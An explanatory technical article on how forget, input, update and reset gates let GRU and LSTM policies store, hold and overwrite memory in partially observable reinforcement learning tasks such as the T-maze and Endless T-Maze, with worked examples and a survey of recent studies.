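# How gating shapes memory in GRU and LSTM reinforcement learning policies

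## What a recurrent policy is, and how GRUs and LSTMs store information

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the function that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights to increase the total reward.

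Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, use the standard definition of a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state of the environment depends only on the current state and action, and the agent observes that state in full. In many practical tasks, the agent cannot observe the full state. For example, a single camera frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. A task is partially observable when one observation does not reveal all the agent needs to choose well, and such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, plus a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observation, not the state.

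An agent's policy needs memory to do better than the current observation allows. Two standard networks with memory are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014. Both control their memory with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous state. It multiplies another vector entry by entry, which sets how much of each entry passes through.

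### The T-maze

The T-maze is a partially observable task in which the agent must remember a single bit. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) introduced it to test an LSTM trained by reward. The agent starts at one end of a corridor N steps long, walks to a T-junction, and must turn north or south to reach a goal placed at random on one side. It cannot see the goal from the junction. Its only clue is a "road sign" that it observes at the starting position and nowhere else.

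Bakker coded each observation as three binary digits. At the start the agent receives 011 or 110, depending on where the goal is. It receives 101 in every corridor square and 010 at the junction. A correct turn earns a reward of 4, and a wrong turn earns −0.1. Either turn ends the episode. Standing still also earns −0.1.

A policy without memory can learn to walk down the corridor, because the correct move is always the same when it observes 101. At the junction, it observes 010 in both kinds of episode, so it goes north with the same probability p in both. The goal is north half the time, so the chance of a correct turn is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p. Changing p through training therefore leaves the expected reward at the junction at 1.95, compared with 4 for an agent that remembers the cue.

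Experiments match the calculation. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reward-based algorithm used in most recent work in this area. In the single-turn maze with a fixed corridor of 5 or 10 steps, the memoryless network turned correctly in 50% of episodes and the LSTM policy in 100%, averaged over ten training runs.

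A policy without recurrence can be given its last k observations at once, but as Bakker points out, a fixed window is useless once the relevant observation falls outside it. In a corridor longer than k steps, the agent does no better than chance. A recurrent network can in principle hold the one relevant bit for any length of time. In Bakker's tests, a small LSTM with three memory cells and twelve ordinary hidden units learned the maze in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps, and its success rate gradually declined for longer ones. An Elman network, an older recurrent design without gates, managed only much shorter corridors under the same training.

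Bakker's second task, balancing a pole on a cart, required both short-term and long-term memory. The network received positions but not velocities, which it could estimate from the last few steps. In half the episodes the left and right pushes were swapped, and an input indicated the mode during the first 50 steps only, so the network had to remember it after that. The Elman network balanced the pole for those 50 steps and then failed. The LSTM kept it up for hundreds or thousands of steps in every run, and indefinitely in two runs out of ten.

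*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) formalizes the T-maze with the maze's layout as the hidden part of the state. An ideal agent's belief would therefore be a probability for each layout.

### The loop of a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy carries a vector h, the hidden state, from step to step. Wang and colleagues split the computation into two functions:

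$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = R(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step t (the observation, often encoded by earlier layers), F is the memory update, and R is the readout, the layers that turn the hidden state into action probabilities or action values. Each step of the loop runs as follows.

1. The environment delivers an observation $x_t$.
2. The memory update combines $x_t$ with the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ to give $h_t$.
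3. The readout maps $h_t$ to a probability or a value for each action.
4. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the next observation arrives.

At the start of each episode, the program resets the hidden state to a fixed value, usually all zeros. The weights in F and R do not change after training, so in the T-maze only the hidden state can carry the cue down the corridor. The memory update runs before the readout at every step, including the one at the junction, so the last update can still overwrite a cue that was kept for the whole corridor.

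The simplest choice for F is $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, where W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of biases, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. This ungated unit recomputes its entire content at every step. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) contrasts it with the LSTM and the GRU, which keep the existing content and add to it. To hold a cue over 50 steps, an ungated network has to recompute it 50 times through the same weights and tanh, while a gated network can carry it forward unchanged.

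### The LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors of equal length: the hidden state h, which the rest of the network receives, and the cell state c, which stores information that the readout may or may not get to use. With the documentation of PyTorch's *LSTM*, a widely used implementation, as the reference, and with slightly tidier symbols, the equations are:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
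$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, so each memory unit has its own value of each gate. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are learned weights, with a separate set for each of the first four lines. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate value, the new content that the cell could write at this step.

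- A forget gate value of 1 carries the old cell value over unchanged, and a value of 0 erases it.
- An input gate value of 1 adds the whole candidate value to the cell, and a value of 0 adds nothing.
- An output gate value of 1 passes the squashed cell value on to the hidden state, and a value of 0 withholds it while the cell keeps its content.

The name "forget gate" is misleading, since a high value means the cell keeps its contents. Gate values come from a sigmoid, so they can approach 0 or 1 but never reach them.

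Older papers use slightly different cells. The LSTM in Chung and colleagues also feeds the cell state into the gates through extra weights, often called peephole connections, which the PyTorch version leaves out. The first LSTMs had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1. Bakker still described forget gates as a recent addition in 2001.

### The GRU

The GRU comes from Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, who designed it as a simpler relative of the LSTM for a supervised task, scoring translated phrases. It has no separate cell state, and two gates instead of three:

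$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The vector $z_t$ is the update gate, $r_t$ is the reset gate, and $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate value.

- An update gate value of 1 replaces the old memory value with the candidate, and a value of 0 keeps the old one.
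- A reset gate value of 1 lets the candidate draw on the old memory value in full, and a value of 0 leaves that value out of the candidate.

The reset gate affects memory only through the candidate state, and the update gate controls how much of that candidate enters memory. In the equations above, the reset gate multiplies the old hidden state before the matrix $U_h$ does, so a reset value near 0 for one unit removes that unit's old value from every unit's candidate. PyTorch's *GRU* applies the gate after the matrix product for efficiency, so a value near 0 removes the entire old state from that unit's candidate. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary supervised experiments that the two forms performed equally well. The difference matters when interpreting a trained network's reset gates, because a reset value applies to the unit supplying information in the first form and to the unit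 receiving it in the second.

### Which way the update gate points

From here on, an update gate value near 1 means "write", as it does for Chung and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. About as many sources use the reverse. Cho and colleagues, who introduced the GRU, multiply the old state by z and the candidate by 1 − z, so for them a value near 1 means "keep". Chung and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, reversed the convention within the same year.

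*Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2019) and *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026), a supervised study of how gates learn, also use the reversed form. So do PyTorch and Flax, a library for the JAX framework. In both libraries, z near 1 means "keep".

The choice of convention has no effect on what a GRU can do. Because 1 − σ(a) = σ(−a), flipping the sign of every weight and bias in the update gate converts one form into the other. The choice does affect how to read results. An average update gate of 0.95 means that a unit holds its content for a long time in PyTorch, but that it rewrites itself almost completely in the convention used here. Raising the update gate's bias likewise has opposite effects in the two conventions, so advice to do so depends on which one is meant.

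### What the two cells share

Both cells update a memory unit by keeping a fraction of its old value, called the retention factor, and adding some of a candidate value. The retention factor is f in an LSTM and 1 − z in a GRU. Multiplying the factors from successive steps shows how fast a stored value fades.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Where the memory sits | cell state c | hidden state h |
| Retention factor | f | 1 − z |
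| Share of the candidate written | i | z |
| What the readout receives | o ⊙ tanh(c) | h, in full |

An LSTM has separate gates for keeping old information and writing new information, so it can retain its whole cell value and add the whole candidate in the same step, and the cell value can grow beyond 1. A GRU uses one gate for both, so a unit that keeps 90% of its old value adds 10% of the candidate. Its hidden state therefore settles into the range from −1 to 1 and stays there, as Jordan and colleagues note. They link this to the GRU's known trouble with unbounded counting, which LSTMs can do easily.

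An LSTM can also store a value without exposing it to the readout, whereas a GRU exposes its whole memory at every step. The GRU has fewer parameters for the same number of units, with three sets of weights to the LSTM's four. When Chung and colleagues compared the cells at equal parameter counts on supervised music and speech tasks, the GRU could have 46 units where the LSTM had 36. Both clearly outperformed ungated units on the speech data, but neither consistently outperformed the other.

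### A one-unit solution to the T-maze

A single GRU unit with hand-chosen weights can solve Bakker's maze. Its update gate has input weights (10, 20, 10), a bias of −25, and recurrent weights of zero. On either cue, 011 or 110, the sum inside the sigmoid is 5 and the gate is about 0.993. On the corridor observation 101 and the junction observation 010, the sum is −5 and the gate is about 0.007. The unit therefore writes at the start and keeps its content everywhere else.

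The candidate uses input weights (−2, 0, 2), with no bias and no recurrent weight. The cue 011 gives a candidate value of tanh(2), or about 0.96, the cue 110 gives about −0.96, and the other two observations give 0. After the first step the hidden state h is about ±0.96. Each later step multiplies it by the retention factor, 0.993, so after 50 steps it is about ±0.68. If 011 marks a goal to the north and the readout sets the probability of going north at the junction to σ(10h), the policy turns the right way more than 99% of the time.

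An LSTM can do the same by keeping its forget gate near 1 throughout and opening its input gate only at the cue. It can also keep its output gate shut until the observation 010 arrives, so that the cue does not reach the readout before the junction. Shutting the output gate is not necessary for reward if the readout ignores the cue in the corridor. Tests on trained networks are needed to find out whether training by reward produces gates that behave this way.

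The tests in common use fall into three kinds, and the one-unit GRU shows what each would give.

- A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations; here it would recover the cue from the sign of h at any point in the corridor.
- An ablation removes or zeroes part of a network to see how behaviour changes; setting h to 0 just before the junction would send the agent back to 50%.
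- An intervention sets activations to chosen values to test whether the action changes as predicted; flipping h from 0.68 to −0.68 should make the agent turn south instead of north.

### Gated policies in 2026

Memory research still commonly uses gated cells. The benchmark of Shchendrigin and colleagues includes both PPO-LSTM and PPO-GRU agents. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), which introduces the POBAX benchmark, still includes a ten-step T-maze task. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) takes its baselines from POBAX, where the standard recurrent agent is a GRU trained with PPO. The paper also notes that the world models PlaNet and Dreamer, which learn to predict their environment, rely on GRU cells.

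Robot controllers use them as well. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes a legged robot that walks without seeing the terrain, using a policy with a 256-unit LSTM that issues a command every 20 milliseconds. On a low-cost four-legged robot with a 76-millisecond delay, the LSTM policy trained in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) succeeded, while a GRU and a transformer failed to converge, though this is a single comparison on one robot. A task may not need recurrence even if the robot's policy has it. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) also uses a 256-unit LSTM, but a version without recurrence preserved its energy savings. The LSTM's input already included the last five time steps, which may be all the history that walking on flat ground requires.

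The strongest alternatives to gated cells are linear recurrent cells, a type of state-space model. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) lists state-space models as the second main type of recurrent policy, alongside the LSTM and GRU. A linear cell updates its memory by $h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B x_t$, where Λ and B are learned matrices and Λ is diagonal. The size of each diagonal entry of Λ acts as the retention factor, and in this basic form it doesn't change with the step or the input. A gated cell can hold its memory through a corridor and overwrite it at the next cue, while a linear cell's memory fades at a constant rate and later layers have to separate the useful information from the rest. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can be enough. When the environment's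 hidden state changes deterministically, a linear filter can carry exactly the information in the belief.

Wang and colleagues compared a GRU with a linear recurrent unit, training both with reinforcement learning. Their first task was a T-maze simplified to remove movement. The agent receives one bit, then a run of blank observations, and must report the bit at the end. The GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, and the linear unit at delays of up to 512. On the other tasks, the GRU usually scored slightly higher. It averaged 843 against 832 on simulated robot control with positions or velocities hidden, and 0.68 against 0.62 on games played from pixels.

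## How the forget and update gates control how long memory lasts

Wang and colleagues trained a GRU policy that carried one bit across 128 blank steps. A gated unit can do this by leaking or by latching. A leaking unit lets the stored value fade, but slowly enough that a usable part remains when the agent needs it. A latching unit uses its own recurrent weight to restore the value to a fixed level at every step.

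### How fast a leaking unit fades

Suppose a unit's retention factor has the same value k at every step, and the unit writes nothing new. Each step multiplies the stored value by k, so after n steps

$$h_n = k^n h_0, \qquad n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln k}$$

where $n_{1/2}$ is the half-life, the number of steps until half the value is left. A factor of 0.99 sounds close to perfect, but it gives a half-life of 69 steps and leaves about 37% after 100. To keep 90% over 100 steps, k has to be the hundredth root of 0.9, or about 0.99895.

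The network controls k through a, the input to the gate's sigmoid. Inverting the sigmoid gives a = ln(k / (1 − k)), so an LSTM's forget gate needs an input of about 6.9 to reach k = 0.99895. A GRU's update gate needs about −6.9, because the GRU retains 1 − z.

| Retention factor k | Forget gate input | Half-life in steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | practically nothing |
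| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.99895 | 6.9 | 658 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 6,931 | 99% |

*The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) uses a handier measure, the characteristic forgetting time T = 1/(1 − k), after which about 37% of the value is left. A forgetting time of T requires a forget gate near 1 − 1/T, which means a gate input near ln(T − 1). The required input grows only logarithmically with T, so doubling T adds about 0.7.

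A network whose gate inputs start near 0 has k near 0.5 and loses about half its memory at every step. Designers therefore often raise the forget gate's bias before training. *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018) introduced chrono initialization, which sets the forget biases to match the expected range of time gaps and gives each input gate the opposite bias. *Naju* (2026) varied the biases in a gated state-space model and found that the forget bias mainly sets the initial retention time, while the input bias sets the initial strength of new writes. These results come from sequence tasks without reward.

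The readout can recover a faded value by amplifying it. With k = 0.99, however, about 0.004% of the value is left after 1,000 steps, so the readout would have to multiply it by more than 20,000, along with any noise or unrelated content in the same unit. Over moderate delays, a memory that fades at a fixed rate can be enough for a policy trained by reward. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) gave a PPO agent two running averages of its past observations, each fading at its own fixed rate, in place of a learned memory. When the T-maze task required a long memory, this agent outperformed one that received a window of recent observations.

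Trained gates vary from step to step, and the stored value shrinks by the product of the factors at each step, so the average gate value can be misleading. If a unit keeps 0.999 of its value on 99 steps and 0.1 on a single step, its average retention is 0.99, the same as in the constant case above, but after the 100 steps it has 9% of its original value instead of 37%. Measuring how long a policy's unit holds a cue therefore requires multiplying its gate values along actual episodes.

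High retention is also hard to learn because the sigmoid flattens out near 1. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) identifies this saturation as a core difficulty of gated networks, since the gradient through a gate vanishes there. At a gate value of 0.99895, a small change in the input moves the gate about 240 times less than at 0.5. The paper proposes a refine gate, an auxiliary gate that adjusts the main one. An LSTM with a refine gate on its forget gate solved synthetic memory tasks that are extremely hard for a standard LSTM, and it gave consistent improvements on reinforcement learning tasks.

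Besides the flat end of the sigmoid, a low starting gate value also makes long memory hard to learn. A gate's bias acts at every step, so a small change in the bias changes what remains of a value stored n steps ago in proportion to $n k^n (1 - k)$. For a gap of 100 steps, this is 0.37 at k = 0.99, 0.09 at k = 0.99895 and effectively zero at k = 0.5. A gate that starts half open therefore gets almost no training signal about a 100-step gap, which is a good reason to start with a high forget bias.

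### A latch holds its value without high retention

The second mechanism works even when the update gate is half open. Wang and colleagues construct a small GRU in which one unit, w, has both gates fixed at ½ and a recurrent weight of 4. The reset gate halves the old value before the weight multiplies it, so the candidate value is tanh(2w), and the update becomes

$$w_{t} = \tfrac{1}{2} w_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2 w_{t-1})$$

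A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, which here means w = tanh(2w). There are three solutions: 0, about 0.957 and about −0.957. The slope of the update shows which of them are stable. A small error around a fixed point gets multiplied by the slope at each step, so the error dies out if the slope's size is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The slope is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(1 - \tanh^2(2w)\right)$$

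At w = 0 the slope is 1.5, so small deviations from zero grow. A unit that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.92 within ten steps. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.58, so an error there shrinks by more than 40% at each step. The unit therefore settles at one of these two values and stays there indefinitely, although its retention factor is only 0.5. Without the recurrent weight, the same gate would halve the stored value at every step.

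Wang and colleagues use the example to show that a GRU with frozen weights can keep a trace of its starting state forever. They pair w with a leaking unit v, which has the same half-open gates but no recurrent weight. The trace of v's starting value halves at each step.

With update gate z, reset gate r and recurrent weight u, the slope at zero is 1 − z + z·r·u. For any nonzero z, the slope exceeds 1 exactly when r·u does. The reset gate and recurrent weight therefore determine whether the latch exists, and the update gate sets how quickly the unit settles into it. Two coupled units can have more complex arrangements of fixed points, which Jordan and colleagues mapped for the GRU.

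A leaking unit can store any value in its range, such as a position or a speed. Stored values fade in proportion, so 0.8 remains twice 0.4. The latch stores only a sign. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.7 both end at 0.957, so a policy can't use the latch to remember how far away an object was. Storing several distinct values takes several latches.

The leaking unit and the latch also respond differently to noise. If a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to each unit at every step, the disturbances accumulate almost undiminished in a leaking unit with k = 0.99895. After 100 steps, a stored 1 has decayed to 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.48, and its sign is wrong roughly 3% of the time. The latch removes part of each disturbance before the next arrives, so w stays near 0.957 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. It settles at the wrong value only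 if noise pushes it past zero.

The two units differ in the same way under steady inputs. Suppose the observations in a corridor add a constant c to the sum inside the candidate's tanh. The leaking unit loses its old content and drifts towards tanh(c), however small c is. The latch keeps two stable states as long as c lies between about −0.53 and 0.53. A stronger input with the opposite sign to the stored value flips the latch if the input lasts long enough. This resistance protects a latched cue from distractions but also makes it harder to replace.

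In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) examined whether full-sized networks rely on this mechanism. They collected hidden states from a network as it processed sequences, ran the network on from each one with the input held constant, and counted the different end states it reached. Before training, most standard cells had a single stable state, so no latch was in use. On tasks that require long-term memory, performance improved only once the number of stable states had grown.

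Lambrechts and colleagues' benchmarks include a T-maze, in which agents trained by reward use a recurrent network to estimate the future reward of each action. The evidence is a correlation, but they also tested a "warmup" procedure that adjusts the weights before training to create more stable states. Warmup greatly improved learning on the long-memory tasks, including the T-maze. It sometimes reduced precision, as one would expect if latches round off the values they store. They responded by running two recurrent networks in parallel and warming up only part of the structure, which preserved both long memory and precision.

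### Slow directions in large networks

In a full-sized policy the units feed into one another, so one unit's retention factor no longer determines how long the network holds a value. The general case requires the step-to-step Jacobian, the matrix J whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i at the next step per small change in unit j now. A small change δ in the hidden state becomes approximately Jδ one step later.

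J only rescales a nudge along one of its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A nudge along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 has a half-life of 69 steps, the same as for a single unit with k = 0.99. Directions with eigenvalues near 1 are called slow modes because nudges along them decay slowly. The spectral radius is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue. Around a fixed point, every small nudge eventually dies out if the spectral radius is below 1, and some nudges grow if it is above 1.

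In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) calculated the eigenvalues for large networks with random weights. In the simplest case, a GRU is at rest with a hidden state of zero, and its biases give every unit the same z and r. The eigenvalues then fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on the retention factor 1 − z, with radius z·r·a, where a measures the typical strength of the random recurrent weights. (The paper uses the reversed convention, so its z is 1 minus the z here.)

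With z = r = 0.5 and a = 1, the disc is centred on 0.5 and reaches 0.75, so even the slowest mode has a half-life of only 2.4 steps. Lowering z to 0.01 moves the whole disc to within 0.005 of 0.99, so the half-lives range from 46 to 138 steps. The spectral radius is 1 − z + z·r·a, which exceeds 1 exactly when r·a does. This is the latch condition with a in place of the recurrent weight u, and the update gate again does not affect it.

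When the network is away from rest, each unit has its own gate value. Can and colleagues increased the random weights that feed the update gate until it was almost fully open for some units and almost shut for others. Eigenvalues then clustered near 1, and in the extreme case the share exactly at 1 matched the share of shut gates. The LSTM's forget gate produced the same clustering.

The other gates mostly affected the spectral radius. It grew roughly with the square root of the weights feeding the GRU's reset gate, and the LSTM's input and output gates had a similar effect. The forget gate changed it only modestly. For some strengths of the recurrent weights, a stronger reset gate also created many unstable fixed points and chaotic activity.

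Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this kind of analysis to derive a formula for the critical gain, the strength of the random weights at which the resting state becomes unstable. With all biases at zero, the critical gain is 2 for both cells, and chaos set in at that value in simulations. A GRU's critical gain depends only on its reset gates. For an LSTM whose units all have the same gate values, it is (1 − f) / (i·o), where f, i and o are the values of the forget, input and output gates.

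That expression implies that raising the forget bias alone can make the resting network unstable. If f = 0.99 while the other two gates stay at 0.5, the critical gain falls from 2 to 0.04, which ordinary random weights exceed. Chrono initialization avoids this by giving the input gate the opposite bias, which sets i to 0.01 and returns the critical gain to 2. Fioratti and colleagues tested their formula by forecasting a chaotic time series with a fixed random network and a trained readout, not by training with reward.

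Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, studied a related network in continuous time, where a slow mode has an eigenvalue near 0 instead of 1. With switch-like update gates, the network reached a marginally stable state, in which small disturbances along many directions neither grow nor die out. This happened over a wide range of weight strengths, without fine-tuning.

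In that state a random network can store graded values. Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied an input for ten times a unit's intrinsic time constant. When the input pointed along a slow direction, the network kept a trace long after the input stopped, and stronger inputs left larger traces. Traces of inputs in other directions decayed quickly. If the gates are sharp but not perfect switches, the state is still slightly unstable, so the memory eventually disappears.

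The gates can also be used to erase a memory. Briefly shutting the output gate resets the state to zero, and a brief input to the update gate can make the network chaotic, which scrambles the memory.

These findings describe what the architecture makes easy before training, not what a trained policy does. Can and colleagues expect the dynamical properties to change during training, and their analysis omits time-varying inputs. They tested training only on a supervised task, in which a 256-unit GRU classified handwritten digits from one pixel at a time. It learned faster and more accurately when it started with more slow modes, and the best recurrent weights were close to the critical value of 2.

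Each new observation changes a policy's gates and therefore its Jacobian. The memory that survives a corridor depends on the product of the Jacobians at every step, and the eigenvalues of any single one may be a poor guide to it. A slow mode also helps the agent only if the cue moves the hidden state along that direction and the readout responds to it. Random weights don't guarantee either condition, so recall lengths have to be measured on the trained policy.

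### An update gate that can close completely

In *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021) criticize LSTMs and GRUs for being unable to leave their memory completely unchanged, because a little information always leaks through a sigmoid gate. They argue that many hidden facts rarely change. For example, a key stays in the agent's pocket until the agent takes it out.

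With a gate input of −9.2, 1% of the stored value is lost in 100 steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the retention factor rounds to exactly 1 once the gate input passes about 17 in the direction that preserves memory. A sigmoid gate can therefore get as close to closed as any task requires. It is harder to train the gate to reach that point and stay there on every irrelevant step.

Gumbsch and colleagues propose a cell named GateL0RD, which updates its memory as a GRU does but computes the gate differently:

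$$z_t = \max(0, \tanh(s_t)), \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the gate's input, computed from the current observation and the old memory, with random noise added during training. Whenever $s_t$ is zero or negative, the gate is exactly 0 and the unit's value stays unchanged. The training objective also includes a penalty, scaled by a constant λ, for every gate that opens, so the cell learns to write only when the benefit outweighs the penalty. In a GRU, a constant memory would mean a constant output. GateL0RD avoids this by computing its output from both the memory and the current input.

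The reinforcement learning test used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. Gumbsch and colleagues took an existing PPO agent with a 64-unit LSTM, replaced the LSTM with GateL0RD and kept the other settings the same. They ran each version ten times on six tasks, such as fetching a key to open a locked door or remembering an object and later walking to its match.

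GateL0RD matched or exceeded the LSTM's success rate on every task, generally with less training. Gumbsch and colleagues had chosen the learning rate by testing the LSTM, so the settings did not favour GateL0RD. On one task, the LSTM did better with a lower learning rate and also reached 100% success, but GateL0RD still learned faster.

They then tested the trained agents on larger versions of two tasks without further training. The door-and-key world grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 tiles, and the object-memory world from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17. GateL0RD succeeded more often than the LSTM in both, although the two had performed about equally in the small versions. Larger worlds require longer walks and therefore longer memory, so this fits the idea that GateL0RD's memory leaks less. However, replacing the LSTM with GateL0RD also changed the output computation and added the penalty and the noise, and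 the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

Gumbsch and colleagues trained GateL0RD to predict the path of a billiard ball, a task without reward. It was just as accurate when they replaced its gate with an ordinary sigmoid gate, but less accurate with a gate that could only be fully open or fully shut. This suggests that GateL0RD's accuracy does not come from the gate's ability to reach exactly zero. The penalty on open gates still requires exact zeros, because it counts how many gates are open.

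The penalty itself had a clearer benefit in another prediction task, where an agent gains control of a robot by reaching a computer. The training data contained a misleading pattern in the timing of actions. GateL0RD, which penalizes the number of open gates, kept its errors low when the pattern was removed. Versions that instead used a sigmoid gate and penalized the size of the gate values predicted very well on data similar to the training data, but much worse without the pattern.

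GateL0RD can also hold graded values, which a single latch cannot. In one task, a sheep disappears behind a wall, and the agent must remember its horizontal position for more than 30 steps to put a cage in the right place. Gumbsch and colleagues trained each network to predict the scene and then used it to plan the agent's actions. Only GateL0RD achieved a mean success rate above 50%. The task tests memory in control, but the networks learned from prediction errors rather than reward.

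The approach depends on hidden facts changing rarely. When a robot arm's unobserved velocity changed continuously, GateL0RD predicted slightly better without the penalty than with it.

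## How the gates write new information and replace the old

A policy that can hold a cue for a long time also has to replace it when it goes out of date. Shchendrigin and colleagues built the Endless T-Maze, a chain of T-mazes, to test this. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new cue for the next junction, and the previous cue no longer matters.

The agent receives three numbers at each step. The first two encode the cue on the first step of a corridor, (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, and are (0, 0) after that. The third is the agent's position along the corridor, from 0 to 1. The reward is +1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn, and −0.01 for every other step. The policy has to remember the cue for the length of the corridor and then replace it with the next one in a single step.

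### One LSTM cell that overwrites

A single LSTM cell with hand-chosen weights can do this. The two cue entries add up to 1 when a cue is visible and to 0 otherwise, so their sum p serves as a "cue present" flag. With all recurrent weights at zero, the flag switches the input of each gate between +6 and −6:

$$f_t = \sigma(6 - 12p_t), \qquad i_t = \sigma(-6 + 12p_t), \qquad \tilde c_t = \tanh\big(3(\text{cue}_1 - \text{cue}_2)\big)$$

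The sigmoid of 6 is 0.9975 and the sigmoid of −6 is 0.0025. Suppose the first corridor shows "left", the second shows "right", and ten blank steps follow each cue.

| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue "left" | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Ten blank steps | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.968 |
| Cue "right" | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | −0.995 | −0.990 |
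| Ten blank steps | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0 | −0.966 |

In the corridor, each step multiplies the cell by 0.9975, so 97.5% of the stored value remains after ten steps. The cell's half-life is 280 steps, so it would still hold 78% of the cue after a corridor of 100 steps. At the second cue, the old value contributes 0.0025 × 0.968, or about 0.002, and the new cue contributes −0.993. If the output gate stays open, the readout only needs to select a left turn at the junction when the cell value is positive and a right turn when it is negative.

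At the cue, the forget gate has to close and the input gate has to open. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9975 while the input gate opened, the cell would add the new cue to the old one. After "left" and then "right", it would hold about −0.03, which is barely on the correct side of zero. After "left", "left", "right", it would hold 0.91, and the agent would turn the wrong way. If the forget gate closed but the input gate didn't open, the cell would be nearly empty.

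A single GRU unit does the same job with the update gate z = σ(−6 + 12p) and the same candidate. Its retention factor, 1 − z = σ(6 − 12p), equals the LSTM's forget gate, so every number in the table also applies to the GRU. The only difference is that the readout receives 0.968 from the GRU and tanh(0.968), or about 0.75, from the LSTM.

### Adding to memory instead of replacing it

The two cells match here because the task only requires keeping or replacing stored information. An LSTM's gates can also take settings that a GRU's single update gate cannot.

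| Forget gate | Input gate | Effect on the LSTM cell | GRU setting with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | keeps the old value | z = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | replaces it with the candidate | z = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | clears it to zero | z = 1 and a candidate of 0 |
| 1 | 1 | adds the candidate to the old value | none |

The setting in the last row corrupts the stored cue in the Endless T-Maze, but it lets the cell count. With both gates at 1 and a candidate of +1 or −1, the cell value goes up or down by one at each step. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed that an LSTM can therefore imitate a machine with several counters. Weiss and colleagues note that this needs only gate values at the ends of their range, which are relatively easy for training to reach and hold.

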